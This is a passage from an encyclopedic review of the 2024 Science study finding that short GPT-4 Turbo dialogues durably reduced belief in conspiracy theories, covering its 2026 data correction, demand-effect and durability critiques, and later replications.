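# Reception and criticism of the 2024 study in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories

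## The 2024 study and the correction of its data in 2026

In September 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation of about eight minutes with a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and that the drop lasted for at least two months. The chatbot, which later became public as DebunkBot, was OpenAI's general language model GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to argue the person out of the theory. Psychologists have long used conspiracy theories as the standard example of a belief that evidence cannot shift, and past estimates put the share of Americans who believe them as high as half.

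Four questions have since been raised about the result. One concerns errors in the published data. The others are whether participants really changed their minds, whether the method works on people who don't take online surveys for pay, and whether it could persuade people of falsehoods just as well. The data errors affect the other three questions because critics and defenders both rely on the 2024 figures.

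### How the experiments worked

Psychologists had usually explained belief in conspiracy theories as a way to satisfy needs, such as a need for control or certainty or a wish to feel unique. On that account, facts are irrelevant because believers want to believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed instead that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too generic. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can hold the same theory for different reasons, so a generic rebuttal tends not to address what convinced a particular person. A language model can draw on a broad store of information to answer the reasons that person gives.

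In response to an open question, each participant first described a conspiracy theory that they found credible and then, on a second page, the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence containing the theory, or "focal conspiracy". The participant rated the sentence on a belief scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds of dialogue with the AI, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, and rated the same sentence again.

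In the treatment dialogues, the model received the participant's theory, their reasons and their rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them against the belief. It could not search the web. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, with lists and headings, so even three rounds contained a lot of argument. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI.

A random 40% of participants instead had a control dialogue in the same format about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The results did not differ significantly among the three topics, so the authors pooled them. The control group is needed because people's ratings vary when they rate the same statement twice, and people selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time. That decline should appear in both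 groups, so the effect of the argument is the additional decline in the treatment group.

The researchers excluded people who named no real conspiracy theory, either because they said they believed none or because the AI classed their answer as something else. They also excluded people who rated their belief in their theory below the midpoint of the scale or said that the AI had summarised it wrongly. An earlier filter had removed people who wrote incoherent answers or failed attention checks. The results therefore describe people who could name a conspiracy theory and leaned towards believing it, a narrower group than the general public.

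All of these exclusions depend on answers people gave before the persuasion began, a fact that became relevant in 2026. A mistake in applying them changes who is in the sample but should not bias the comparison between treatment and control, because participants were still randomly assigned to their conversations.

The participants in the two main experiments were Americans from CloudResearch Connect, a pool of people who take online studies for pay. In Study 1, run in January 2024, they also rated the 15 well-known theories of the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory (BCTI) before and after the conversation. The authors worried that this list had suggested ideas to participants, since an unusually high share went on to name a theory of their own. For Study 2, run in two waves in February and March 2024, they dropped the list and softened the wording of the opening question. They also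 disabled pasting to keep participants from submitting answers written by another chatbot.

### What the authors reported in 2024

In Study 1, belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, the gap was 12.3 points (interval 10.07 to 14.72). Relative to its starting level, belief fell by 21.43% after treatment dialogues and 1.04% after control dialogues in Study 1, and by 19.41% and 2.94% in Study 2. In a smaller supplementary experiment on Lucid, a panel whose members pay less attention to surveys, the gap was 10.99 points.

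These effects are large for research on persuasion. In standard deviations, which psychologists often use to compare studies with different scales, they were 1.15 in Study 1 and 0.79 in Study 2. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average of 0.16 for other attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, such as warning people in advance or arguing with randomly chosen participants. The comparison is rough because those attempts had different aims and often different audiences, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters.

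Points and percent are easy to confuse in coverage of this study. Someone who starts at 80 on the belief scale and falls by the Study 1 average of 21.43% loses about 17 points and ends near 63, so they still think the theory is more likely true than false. If everyone fell by exactly that percentage, only those who started below about 64 would cross the midpoint.

The 20% reduction in belief is an average across treated participants, whose individual results varied. In Study 1, 27.4% of them ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. Roughly a quarter of the treated believers therefore stopped leaning towards their theory, which fits the headlines about people leaving the "rabbit hole". Nearly three quarters still leaned towards their theory or were undecided, many with less confidence than before.

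The authors sorted the conspiracy theories that participants discussed into 12 common types and found a significant drop in belief for 11 of them, including theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.61 points) and about COVID-19 (11.79 points). The effect was weaker among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, at an estimated 5.84 points, with an interval from 0.33 to 11.35 that only just excludes zero. The paper also included results on belief in theories that the conversation did not cover, and a professional fact-checker's review of a sample of the AI's claims.

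### Reception

*Science* put the paper on its cover, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). Altmetric's *Overview of attention for article published in Science, September 2024* counted 126 news outlets that covered it. They included The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Atlantic, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026), which also reported that the paper had 192 citations by June 2026.

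In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize for the most outstanding paper of the year. Costello, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, told the university's writer Jason Bittel in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* (2026) that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected. The surprise led the team to re-check all the data, but the public files still contained faults that surfaced three months after the prize.

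### The expression of concern

In May 2026 the authors told *Science* that something was wrong with their public data. On 11 June the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that a paper has possible problems that are still being examined. Such a notice is milder than a retraction and is not a finding of misconduct.

It is not entirely clear who first noticed the inconsistencies. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (2026), the publisher's release announcing the notice, Meagan Phelan wrote that the authors "were later made aware" of inconsistencies that made some of the printed values hard to reproduce. This wording suggests that someone else tried to reproduce them first, though Phelan names nobody. The authors then investigated and reported two faults.

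The first problem was that the published analysis code did not apply the manuscript's rules for screening participants as written. Running the code therefore produced a different sample from following the text.

The second problem was a set of extra rows in the public dataset, which the notice calls "spliced" and traces to a code-merging error. An online experiment leaves its records in several files, which a script has to join person by person, and a faulty join can produce rows that match no actual participant. This is potentially worse than the screening problem, because a spliced row might pair one person's first rating with another person's second. Phelan's text does not explain how the rows were put together. If the mixing was haphazard, it would mostly add noise, which obscures a real difference more often than it creates one. To create a gap of 12 or 17 points, the error would have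 to affect the treatment group differently from the control group.

Along with the admission, the authors sent *Science* the raw data, a corrected analysis and new results. They reported that the new results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that "none of the findings or conclusions will change" and declined to give details while the journal was reviewing the files. Within two days, a Chinese news report from Sina, *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), called the affair a false alarm. This was premature, because the authors were still the only people known to have seen the new results and vouched for them.

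### The corrected data

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files on Dryad, a public repository for research data, to replace the faulty ones that had been there since August 2024. The entry, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), keeps the old version in its history, so anyone can compare the two. The corrected samples are smaller.

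| | Manuscript, 2024 | Correction, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 | 1,553 (methods section) | 1,346 |
| Both studies | 2,190 (abstract) | 2,094 records after screening, of which 2,044 have complete belief ratings |

The left-hand column lists 774 participants for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327, which is 137 more than the 2,190 in the abstract. A likely reason is that the Study 2 figure includes people who were excluded. According to the accepted manuscript, 90.6% of participants in Study 2 found the AI's summary accurate and the rest were excluded, but the step-by-step count that ends at 1,553 never subtracts them. Applying the 90.6% to 1,553 gives 1,407, which is also the sum of the men, women and others listed for Study 2. Adding the 774 from Study 1 gives 2,181, nine fewer than in the abstract.

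Study 1 has a similar discrepancy. The methods section starts from 1,190 people and lists how many dropped out at each stage. Subtracting them all leaves 753, but the authors report 774. The confusion over screening therefore affected the text as well as the code, and a careful reader could have found part of it by checking the arithmetic. None of this shows that the effect was wrong.

The correction removed a net 26 records from Study 1, a little over 3%. The total number of records added or removed could be larger, since the corrected screening may have added some people while excluding others. The new files include a table of people who appear in the records more than once and another that traces every response, including test records, through the screening. Outsiders can now follow who was added and who was removed, which was hard to do before.

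Costello and colleagues also mislabelled a statistic in 2024, when they described their main results as regressions "with robust standard errors". In the correction, they state that the original code used model-based standard errors, and they keep those. This choice does not change the estimate, only the width of the interval around it. Unlike robust errors, model-based errors assume that ratings vary equally in the two groups. That assumption looks doubtful here, because some treated participants' ratings fell a long way and others' hardly moved, whereas most controls' ratings probably stayed close to where they began.

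The direction of the resulting error can be worked out. Write s for the scatter of the ratings and n for the number of people, with T for treatment and C for control. The squared standard error of the difference between the groups is then roughly:

- robust: s²(T)/n(T) + s²(C)/n(C)
- model-based: s²(T)/n(C) + s²(C)/n(T)

The second, model-based formula divides each group's variance by the size of the other group. The treatment group made up 60% of the sample. If it also had the higher variance, this formula gives the larger result, and the printed intervals were, if anything, slightly too wide. The fault therefore seems to be in the description and to have little bearing on whether the effect is real.

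The description on Dryad includes a revised abstract in which the reduction is still about 20%, but it gives no new versions of the 16.8 and 12.3 points. The effects quoted above are therefore those of 2024. The authors placed the detailed list of corrections, a summary table and the full code in a second package on Zenodo, another public repository. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an erratum in *Science* or of a notice lifting the expression of concern.

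Both headline effects are more than ten standard errors from zero, and their confidence intervals would have to become over five times as wide to include zero. A change of a few percent in the sample is very unlikely to widen them that much. The weaker results are less secure. For example, the interval for people who considered their theory extremely important began at 0.33 points, and moving a handful of records could push that lower bound to either side of zero. Anyone relying on that result rather than the average has reason to check the corrected figure first.

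The best evidence that the average effect did not result from the merging error comes from two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist there who had commented on the paper for The New York Times in 2024, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results. Their experiments collected new data, so the error in the original files could not have affected them. The Retraction Watch article does not report sample sizes or effects for these experiments, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

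Shortly after publication, a user of PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, objected that the authors made claims "with little information on how to assess their credibility". Others replied that the paper answered many of the user's questions, and Phelan told Retraction Watch that the 2026 inconsistencies were unrelated to the comment. Nobody in the thread seems to have noticed those inconsistencies. Finding them would have required running the code and counting the rows. Nyhan thinks journals should reproduce a paper's results in full from the authors' data and code before accepting it. In Nyhan's view, such a check would be imperfect but "could help to prevent a lot of problems".

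## Whether the change in belief is real and lasts

After talking to the AI, participants gave their conspiracy theory a lower rating. David Rand told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the conversations had "really fundamentally changed people's minds". Daniel Toribio-Flórez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, said more cautiously in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024) that with some committed believers, the AI had only cast doubt on the theory. Both took the ratings to be sincere, but people can give a lower rating for reasons that have little to do with what they believe.

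### The demand-effect objection

A demand effect arises when participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. In the 2024 experiments, the AI spent three rounds arguing that the participant's theory was wrong, so almost everyone in the treatment group must have known which way the second rating was supposed to go. People in the control group talked about firefighters or pets and were under no such pressure. Comparing the two groups removes the drift from rating the same sentence twice, but not the effect of this pressure. In principle, politeness could account for the whole gap of 12 to 17 points between the groups.

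No outside critic seems to have published this objection to the 2024 study, but it is a standard worry about survey experiments, and the team has tried to answer it in later papers.

Under this pressure, some participants might report a lower belief rating to be agreeable while privately believing as much as before. Others might briefly feel that they had lost an argument and lower their rating by a few points, then raise it again the next day. A follow-up survey should detect these temporary drops, but participants who lowered their rating to be agreeable could do so again.

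### What the 2024 data can rule out

Costello and colleagues used the BCTI ratings from Study 1 to test whether the conversation also reduced belief in theories it had not covered. Average belief fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. Two months later, treated participants were still 2.46 points below where they had started. Belief in theories that participants had initially believed fell more, by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 in the control group.

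These results count against a narrow demand effect, in which people lower only their rating of the theory the AI argued about. They are much weaker evidence against a broad one, in which people also lower their ratings of other theories, because anyone who has just heard at length why one conspiracy theory is false can guess what the researchers think of the moon-landing hoax. About a third of the 4.69-point gap also comes from the rise in the control group, which has no obvious reason.

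The researchers contacted Study 1 participants again after ten days and after two months, and belief in the focal conspiracy had hardly moved since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points either side of zero. This result is harder to dismiss as a passing concession, which would have worn off by then.

About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their theory. Costello and colleagues therefore recalculated the effect as if all of them had returned to their original rating, which left a gap of 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.47 to 15.93). This assumption is pessimistic but not the worst case, since some of them might have ended up more convinced than they began. If the missing 14% are counted as showing no effect, the gap among those who completed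 the follow-up must have averaged nearly 15 points, a little below the original 16.8.

The remaining possibility is that participants gave insincere answers each time they were asked. They were answering the same researchers about the same sentence, and many probably remembered what the AI had argued. Self-reports can't rule this out, though it is hard to believe that hundreds of people kept up a false answer for two months with nothing to gain. Also, only Study 1 included the two-month follow-up, so the original claim of durability rests on one sample of fewer than 800 people. In the 2026 correction, Costello and colleagues kept the original restrictions on the follow-up analysis.

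In Study 2, treated participants were more willing than controls to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the conspiracy theory (an effect of 0.39, apparently in standard deviations) and to ignore or argue with people who believe it (0.42). They were slightly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but the difference was not statistically significant (−0.12, p = 0.12). Few people wanted to protest in the first place, so there was little room for a drop. The correction limits the protest analysis to the second wave of Study 2.

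Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actions because stating them carries little risk. A participant can say in a survey that they would argue with a friend without endangering the friendship. These answers are also as open to a demand effect as the belief ratings. The researchers did not record whether anyone actually unfollowed an account.

### Separating the pressure from the evidence

*Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment by the same team with 1,297 participants, provides a better test of whether people lower their ratings to please the researchers. It had eight treatment arms, each with a different version of the dialogue. In one arm, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. These participants were still under pressure to change their minds, so anyone trying to please the researchers should have lowered their ratings as well,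 but the effect disappeared.

The effect held up in all the other variations the authors list. It held up when the researchers told participants outright that the AI aimed to change their minds, which ought to strengthen a demand effect, and when they asked participants to debate the AI, which gives people permission to resist. It also held up with short answers and with an AI that offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade.

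The null result in the no-evidence arm does not fully rule out a demand effect. Eight equal arms would have about 160 people each. If ratings vary as much as they did in Study 1, comparing two arms of that size gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. A demand effect of 3 or 4 points could therefore go undetected, though one of 12 to 17 points could not. An AI without evidence may also argue badly, and people may feel less pressure to concede to a weak argument.

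An experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories gives an idea of how large the remaining demand effect could be. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, studied 1,224 American believers in January 2025 for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The chatbot was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One group had a debunking dialogue with it, another talked to it about working from home, and a third only read a notice that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it.

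The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat did, and by 9.26 points more than the warning notice did. The notice alone lowered belief by just under 4 points more than the unrelated chat, about 30% of the dialogue's effect. Some of that drop may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and some may be a sincere reaction to the notice.

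The authors conclude that demand effects cannot explain their result, since the notice would have produced them too. This is slightly too strong, because reading one notice puts less pressure on participants than a conversation in which the AI keeps replying. But the no-evidence arm of *Just the facts* did include the conversation. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that demand accounts for more than a minor share of the effect.

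People might also lower their ratings because they defer to a machine they consider neutral and well informed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 participants who held either a conspiracy belief or some other poorly supported belief. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and they varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell, with no significant differences between the conditions.

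The effect doesn't require people to think they are talking to a machine. The experiment is less informative about whether participants reported the change they thought was wanted, because the AI argued with facts in every condition and no group faced pressure to agree without also hearing those facts. Still, most people probably care more about pleasing an expert than a program, so if this pressure had a large effect, reported belief should have dropped more among participants who thought they were talking to a human expert.

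### Whether facts do the work

*Just the facts* also supports the team's view that evidence is what persuades people. Only reasoning-based tactics statistically accounted for the change in belief, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence.

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, found that belief in conspiracy theories fell without participants being given new facts. In April 2024 they surveyed 2,036 Americans. For most believers, they picked a conspiracy theory that the person had rated 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. One group then talked to a chatbot that practised "street epistemology", which explores how someone came to a belief instead of arguing against it. A second group wrote down their reservations about the theory, and a third wrote down their reasons for believing it.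 Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

In Meyer and colleagues' study, belief fell after people wrote down their own doubts, which suggests that an AI with a vast store of facts may be unnecessary. But the study had no untreated control group, and people selected for high ratings usually give lower ones when asked again, which may explain part of the drop. Consistent with this, belief fell even among people who had only listed reasons in favour of their theory, and about as much among people who reflected on everyday claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Reflection may well have some effect of its own, but this design can't separate it from the drop expected on a second rating.

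The team's own later work is more of a problem for the explanation that facts alone change belief. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran the dialogues within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had few facts to offer. It relied less on rational argument than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution or asked open questions. Participants' belief in their own theories still fell about 7 points more than in the control group, and the result after Kirk's death was similar.

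Seven points is about half the size of the 2024 effects. This suggests that supplying facts matters a good deal, but that an AI can also reduce belief by pointing out how little anyone knows. Participants who read a fixed list of the known facts ended only 1 or 2 points below the control group, so the dialogue's advantage seems to come from answering a particular person's reasons, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed in 2024.

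Costello and his colleagues also presented their original result as a challenge to theories that explain conspiracy beliefs by psychological needs. Toribio-Flórez rejects this inference, and it does go further than the data, because showing that evidence works doesn't show that meeting people's needs would fail. The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that information alone is unlikely to have a large effect on a belief that ties someone to their family, religion or political group. Costello agreed that the conversations won't always win over true believers.

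### How long the change lasts

Later experiments have not found the effect to last almost completely, as it did in Study 1. Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to six weeks, and 896 of the 1,224 returned. The researchers used each person's immediate change in belief to predict their change at follow-up. The coefficient was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the effect had fully lasted and 0 that it had disappeared. They interpreted this as about half the effect surviving.

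The treatment group's averages show a more lasting change than that. Belief averaged 82.3 before the dialogue, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 a month later, so about 80% of the drop remained. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the lost effect to the control group, where belief drifted down over the month, narrowing the gap between the groups.

The decline was steeper with another method. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. The treatment group worked through about 24 illustrated lessons on election security and claims of fraud, while the control group studied the three branches of government. Both groups could ask an AI tutor questions, but it did not try to persuade them. Participants in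 both groups earned bonuses for correct quiz answers, but not for changing their beliefs.

| Confidence in elections, gap between groups (points on a 0–100 scale) | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| US elections in general, all participants | 9.58 | 3.62 |
| US elections in general, those who began below the midpoint | 14.7 | 4.47 |
| 2020 election, all participants | 10.86 | 3.43 |
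| 2020 election, those who began below the midpoint | 15.19 | 5.07 |

Stagnaro and colleagues describe the remaining effect as a third to a half of the original, but by these numbers it is between 30% and 38%. Forgetting may not explain all of the decline. The researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their old view, which lowers the estimate. Trump had also won the election in the meantime, which probably made Republicans in the control group more trusting, and their confidence did rise slightly. Even so, the title uses the word "durably" for an effect that shrank by about two thirds in two weeks.

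This study was also meant to address demand effects. Stagnaro and colleagues argue that any pressure should be equal in the two groups, because both did the same task on topics that presented American government as working well. But the match is imperfect, because only the treatment group learned what the researchers considered the right answers about fraud, and its members stated their beliefs just after taking a paid quiz on those answers.

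Costello, Rabb and colleagues used a different kind of follow-up, asking about events that had not yet happened at the time of the dialogue, so participants couldn't simply repeat their earlier answers from memory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman appeared on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people.

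After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan and found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about it (0.46 points lower, p = 0.75). General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.33 points lower than among controls, but the interval only just excluded zero. The researchers call the evidence for lasting effects suggestive, which seems right given that the effect was not significant for one of the two events.

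### What the ratings leave out

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), Claire Wardle and David Scales of Cornell University and the independent researcher Pete Brown object to the 2024 study's method. They accept that experiments can detect an effect, but argue that ratings before and after a conversation miss how people interpret the chatbot, which can determine whether they listen to it. An experiment is supposed to control what participants receive, but in the study a one-paragraph prompt produced 1.4 million words of AI replies, and every conversation was different.

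*"Stupid robot" or "enlightening, smart technology"?* (2026), a study of the published 2024 transcripts with Brown as lead author, found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others got angry or argued that liberals had programmed all chatbots.

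The 2024 statistics partly support this. The effect was smaller among people who trusted AI less and among those who considered the theory more important to their worldview. But when Costello and colleagues estimated effects for different kinds of participants, they still found a reduction of about 10 points for a typical person with minimal trust in AI. The angry quotations come from people who said the AI had not convinced them, and they don't show how common such reactions were.

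Wardle and colleagues also suggest that some people may defer to the machine's authority without weighing what it says. The human-expert label can't settle this, since experts have authority too. The no-evidence arm of *Just the facts* is a better test. The same AI had no effect when it gave no evidence, so its authority alone was evidently not enough to change beliefs.

They also worry that arguing with a chatbot may leave some people more convinced than before, which an average can hide. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reports that 17% of users of the public DebunkBot website ended up more certain, but there was no control group, and some ratings rise by chance. If the dialogues cause a backlash, belief should rise more often among treated participants than among controls, a comparison that the 2024 data allow. Costello, Pennycook and Rand do not seem to have published a reply to the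 critique, though Wardle and colleagues thank them for supporting the analysis of the transcripts.

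## Whether the method works beyond paid survey participants

All participants in the 2024 experiments were paid volunteers in an online study. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, the commentary published alongside the paper in *Science*, Bago and Bonnefon (2024) asked how well the result would generalize beyond such people. They were impressed by the size of the effect, comparing the drop in belief of about 16 points with the one to six points that earlier interventions had achieved by encouraging people to think analytically. They wrote that a way to correct false beliefs on a large scale "may be within reach".

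They also worried that many conspiracy believers would never join a scientific study or agree to talk to an AI that sets out to challenge them, because conspiracy believers tend to distrust scientific institutions. They thought the method might do less against beliefs that people hold lightly, and that new conspiracy theories might spread before a model's training data contains anything about them.

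### Who was in the samples

Costello and colleagues conceded in the paper that they had tested the method only on paid American participants and not on active members of conspiracy groups.

The researchers' small experiment on Lucid, the less attentive panel, offers limited evidence that the method doesn't need unusually diligent readers. The effect was about 11 points, close to that of Study 2, though Lucid's members might have skimmed the AI's long replies and learned nothing. But people on Lucid have also signed up to answer surveys for money.

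Differences between participants give a better idea of how the AI would affect people who don't take surveys. It had less effect on people with little trust in institutions or AI, and on those whose theory mattered most to them. In early coverage, Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported a smaller reduction among people with entrenched beliefs, and Toribio-Flórez stressed to Science Media Centre Spain how much the effect varied from person to person.

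Bago and Bonnefon expect distrust of institutions to also keep believers out of studies. If they are right, survey panels contain too few distrustful people, and the average reduction of 12 to 17 points is larger than it would be among believers in general. The method would probably still have some effect, since belief also fell among people with minimal trust in AI. But those people had agreed to take part, and those who refuse may be harder to persuade.

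Payment may also keep people in the conversation. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, Costello and colleagues assigned half of their participants to a debunking dialogue, and 32 people in that group, roughly 8%, left before the end. Three people left the group that debated cats and dogs with the AI, and nobody left the group that read a list of facts. The researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged, so the departures don't inflate the result, but they suggest that some people would rather quit than be argued with, even when paid. But in the experiment after Charlie Kirk's death, under 3% of the debunking group left, about the same share as in the cats-and-dogs group.

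### Visitors to the public website

The team expected press attention and had a public DebunkBot website ready for it. Costello gave Justin Dollman access to the data, and Dollman analysed the first few months. The site had drawn over 30,000 visitors by January 2025 and later more than 100,000, according to *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, a Masters of Scale podcast episode with Rand. These unpaid visitors are the largest group so far to have tried the method outside a survey panel.

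Only about a tenth of the people in Dollman's weekly counts finished the conversation. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

Six percent of respondents rated their theory at 0 both before and after the dialogue, so they had no belief for the AI to reduce. Another 3% gave 50 both times, which is where the slider starts, and may have clicked through without moving it. The most common pair of ratings, at 9%, was 100 before and 100 after. Dollman suspects that these people misunderstood the scale or were trolling, though some may have been the committed believers that the site was meant for.

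Visitors also differed greatly from the American public. 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of those who finished withheld their data. Dollman especially regrets this, because people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study.

This self-selection could push the result either way. Many visitors had presumably read that the chatbot changes minds, and curious, open-minded people may be easier to persuade. But the site's invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" may attract people who want to beat the machine. Dollman found that wording somewhat antagonistic, since it implies that anyone who changes their mind has lost.

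The website also had no control group, and some ratings would have fallen anyway, especially those that started at 100. But in the 2024 study, average belief hardly changed among paid participants who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. If website visitors behave like them, chance alone should produce nearly as many increases as decreases. Decreases on the website outnumbered increases by more than three to one, so the conversation probably had some effect.

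The size of the effect is unclear, because unpersuaded visitors may have closed the page before giving a second rating. So many people left early that even a modest tendency for the unpersuaded to leave could raise the share who appear persuaded. Dollman calls the analysis a replication, but without random assignment it can't reproduce the 2024 study's main finding, which was a difference between two groups.

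### Beliefs tied to identity

The team's later experiments applied the method to more kinds of belief but included few new kinds of participants. The experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories is a demanding test because these theories are centuries old and tied to prejudice. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, published the study, and J. Weekly describes the researchers as affiliated with the ADL's Center for Antisemitism Research.

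About half of the online participants whom Rabb and colleagues screened rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above the midpoint, and these 1,224 people went on to the experiment. Their belief fell by 13.1 points, which is between the two main results of the 2024 study, so a theory's link to prejudice doesn't seem to make belief in it much harder to reduce. Sixty percent of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are engineering demographic change, were each made by only one person, so a prepared leaflet would have missed most of them.

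The dialogue did not make participants as a whole view Jews more favourably. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.33 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 3.49 to 11.2). A month later, the difference in attitudes among these people was no longer significant in a direct comparison of the groups, although the difference in conspiracy belief remained.

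The other large study of a politically charged belief concerned claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans from Lucid who endorsed such claims. In one kind of dialogue, the AI tailored information to the participant's claim, and in another it also appealed to the participant's values. Both kinds lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was false. The two kinds did not differ significantly, so the appeal to values apparently added little.

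The two projects' results seem to differ for the most committed believers. Hopkins and colleagues found the largest decreases among the strongest election deniers, whereas Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect among people in the top quarter for antisemitic belief and among those who viewed Jews least favourably. The 2024 study also found a weaker effect among people who considered their theory very important.

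These results may be compatible, because they measure different things. Someone who rates a claim at 95 has more room to drop than someone who rates it at 60, and high ratings tend to drift down anyway. A person can be almost certain that an election was stolen without building a worldview around it. Commitment to a theory because it matters to a person's outlook or fits a whole set of similar beliefs seems to be a more serious obstacle than certainty. Such commitment is probably also more common in the conspiracy groups that nobody in this line of research has recruited from.

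Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored both projects, and both recruited from American survey panels. Independent evidence is more limited. It includes the Dartmouth experiments and a University of Maryland thesis that found no effect among 25 participants. If ratings vary as much as they did in Study 1, two groups of 12 or 13 people give a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A trial that small could easily miss an effect as large as the original one, so its null result is very weak evidence against the method.

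### Lightly held beliefs

Bago and Bonnefon suspected the method might work less well on superficial beliefs than on elaborate ones. Someone who picked up a claim without thinking about it may have no reasons to give, leaving the AI nothing specific to answer.

The evidence so far weakly suggests that the effect extends beyond convinced believers in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that debunking still substantially lowered average belief among Americans who were uncertain about a theory rather than convinced by it. The human-expert experiment, which also covered poorly supported beliefs other than conspiracy theories, supports the same conclusion.

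The Kirk experiment offers some support for the commentary's view. Costello and colleagues found that the dialogue worked somewhat better on people who started out more convinced. They estimated that a participant who began 20 points higher lost about 3 points more. The Trump experiment showed no such pattern. A low rating is also only a rough sign of a superficial belief, since people can think hard about a question and remain unsure. A direct test would take people with the same level of belief and compare those who give detailed reasons with those who give hardly any.

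Bago and Bonnefon also wondered whether the method would work on pseudoscience, health myths, climate scepticism and political extremism, where people may resist correction for other reasons. They expected beliefs that already respond to evidence, such as those about the climate, to respond even better to an AI that can answer at length.

### Theories about events a few days old

Bago and Bonnefon's commentary gave the days after an assassination attempt on an elected official as an example of a time when new conspiracy theories emerge. The study's team had already run an experiment in such circumstances between 16 and 24 July 2024, two months before the commentary appeared.

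An earlier version of the paper by Costello and colleagues covered only this event and reported a sample of 789 people. The estimates of the effect come from the 472 who held a conspiratorial view. They included Democrats who thought the attempt was faked and Republicans who thought it was an inside job. The later version adds the experiment on Kirk's death, which had 1,982 participants, 1,042 of them believers. The first experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the second used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

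| Change compared with the cats-and-dogs chat (points on a 0–100 scale) | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −6.95 | −7.48 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −6.96 | −7.46 |
| Belief in hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.56 | −7.64 |
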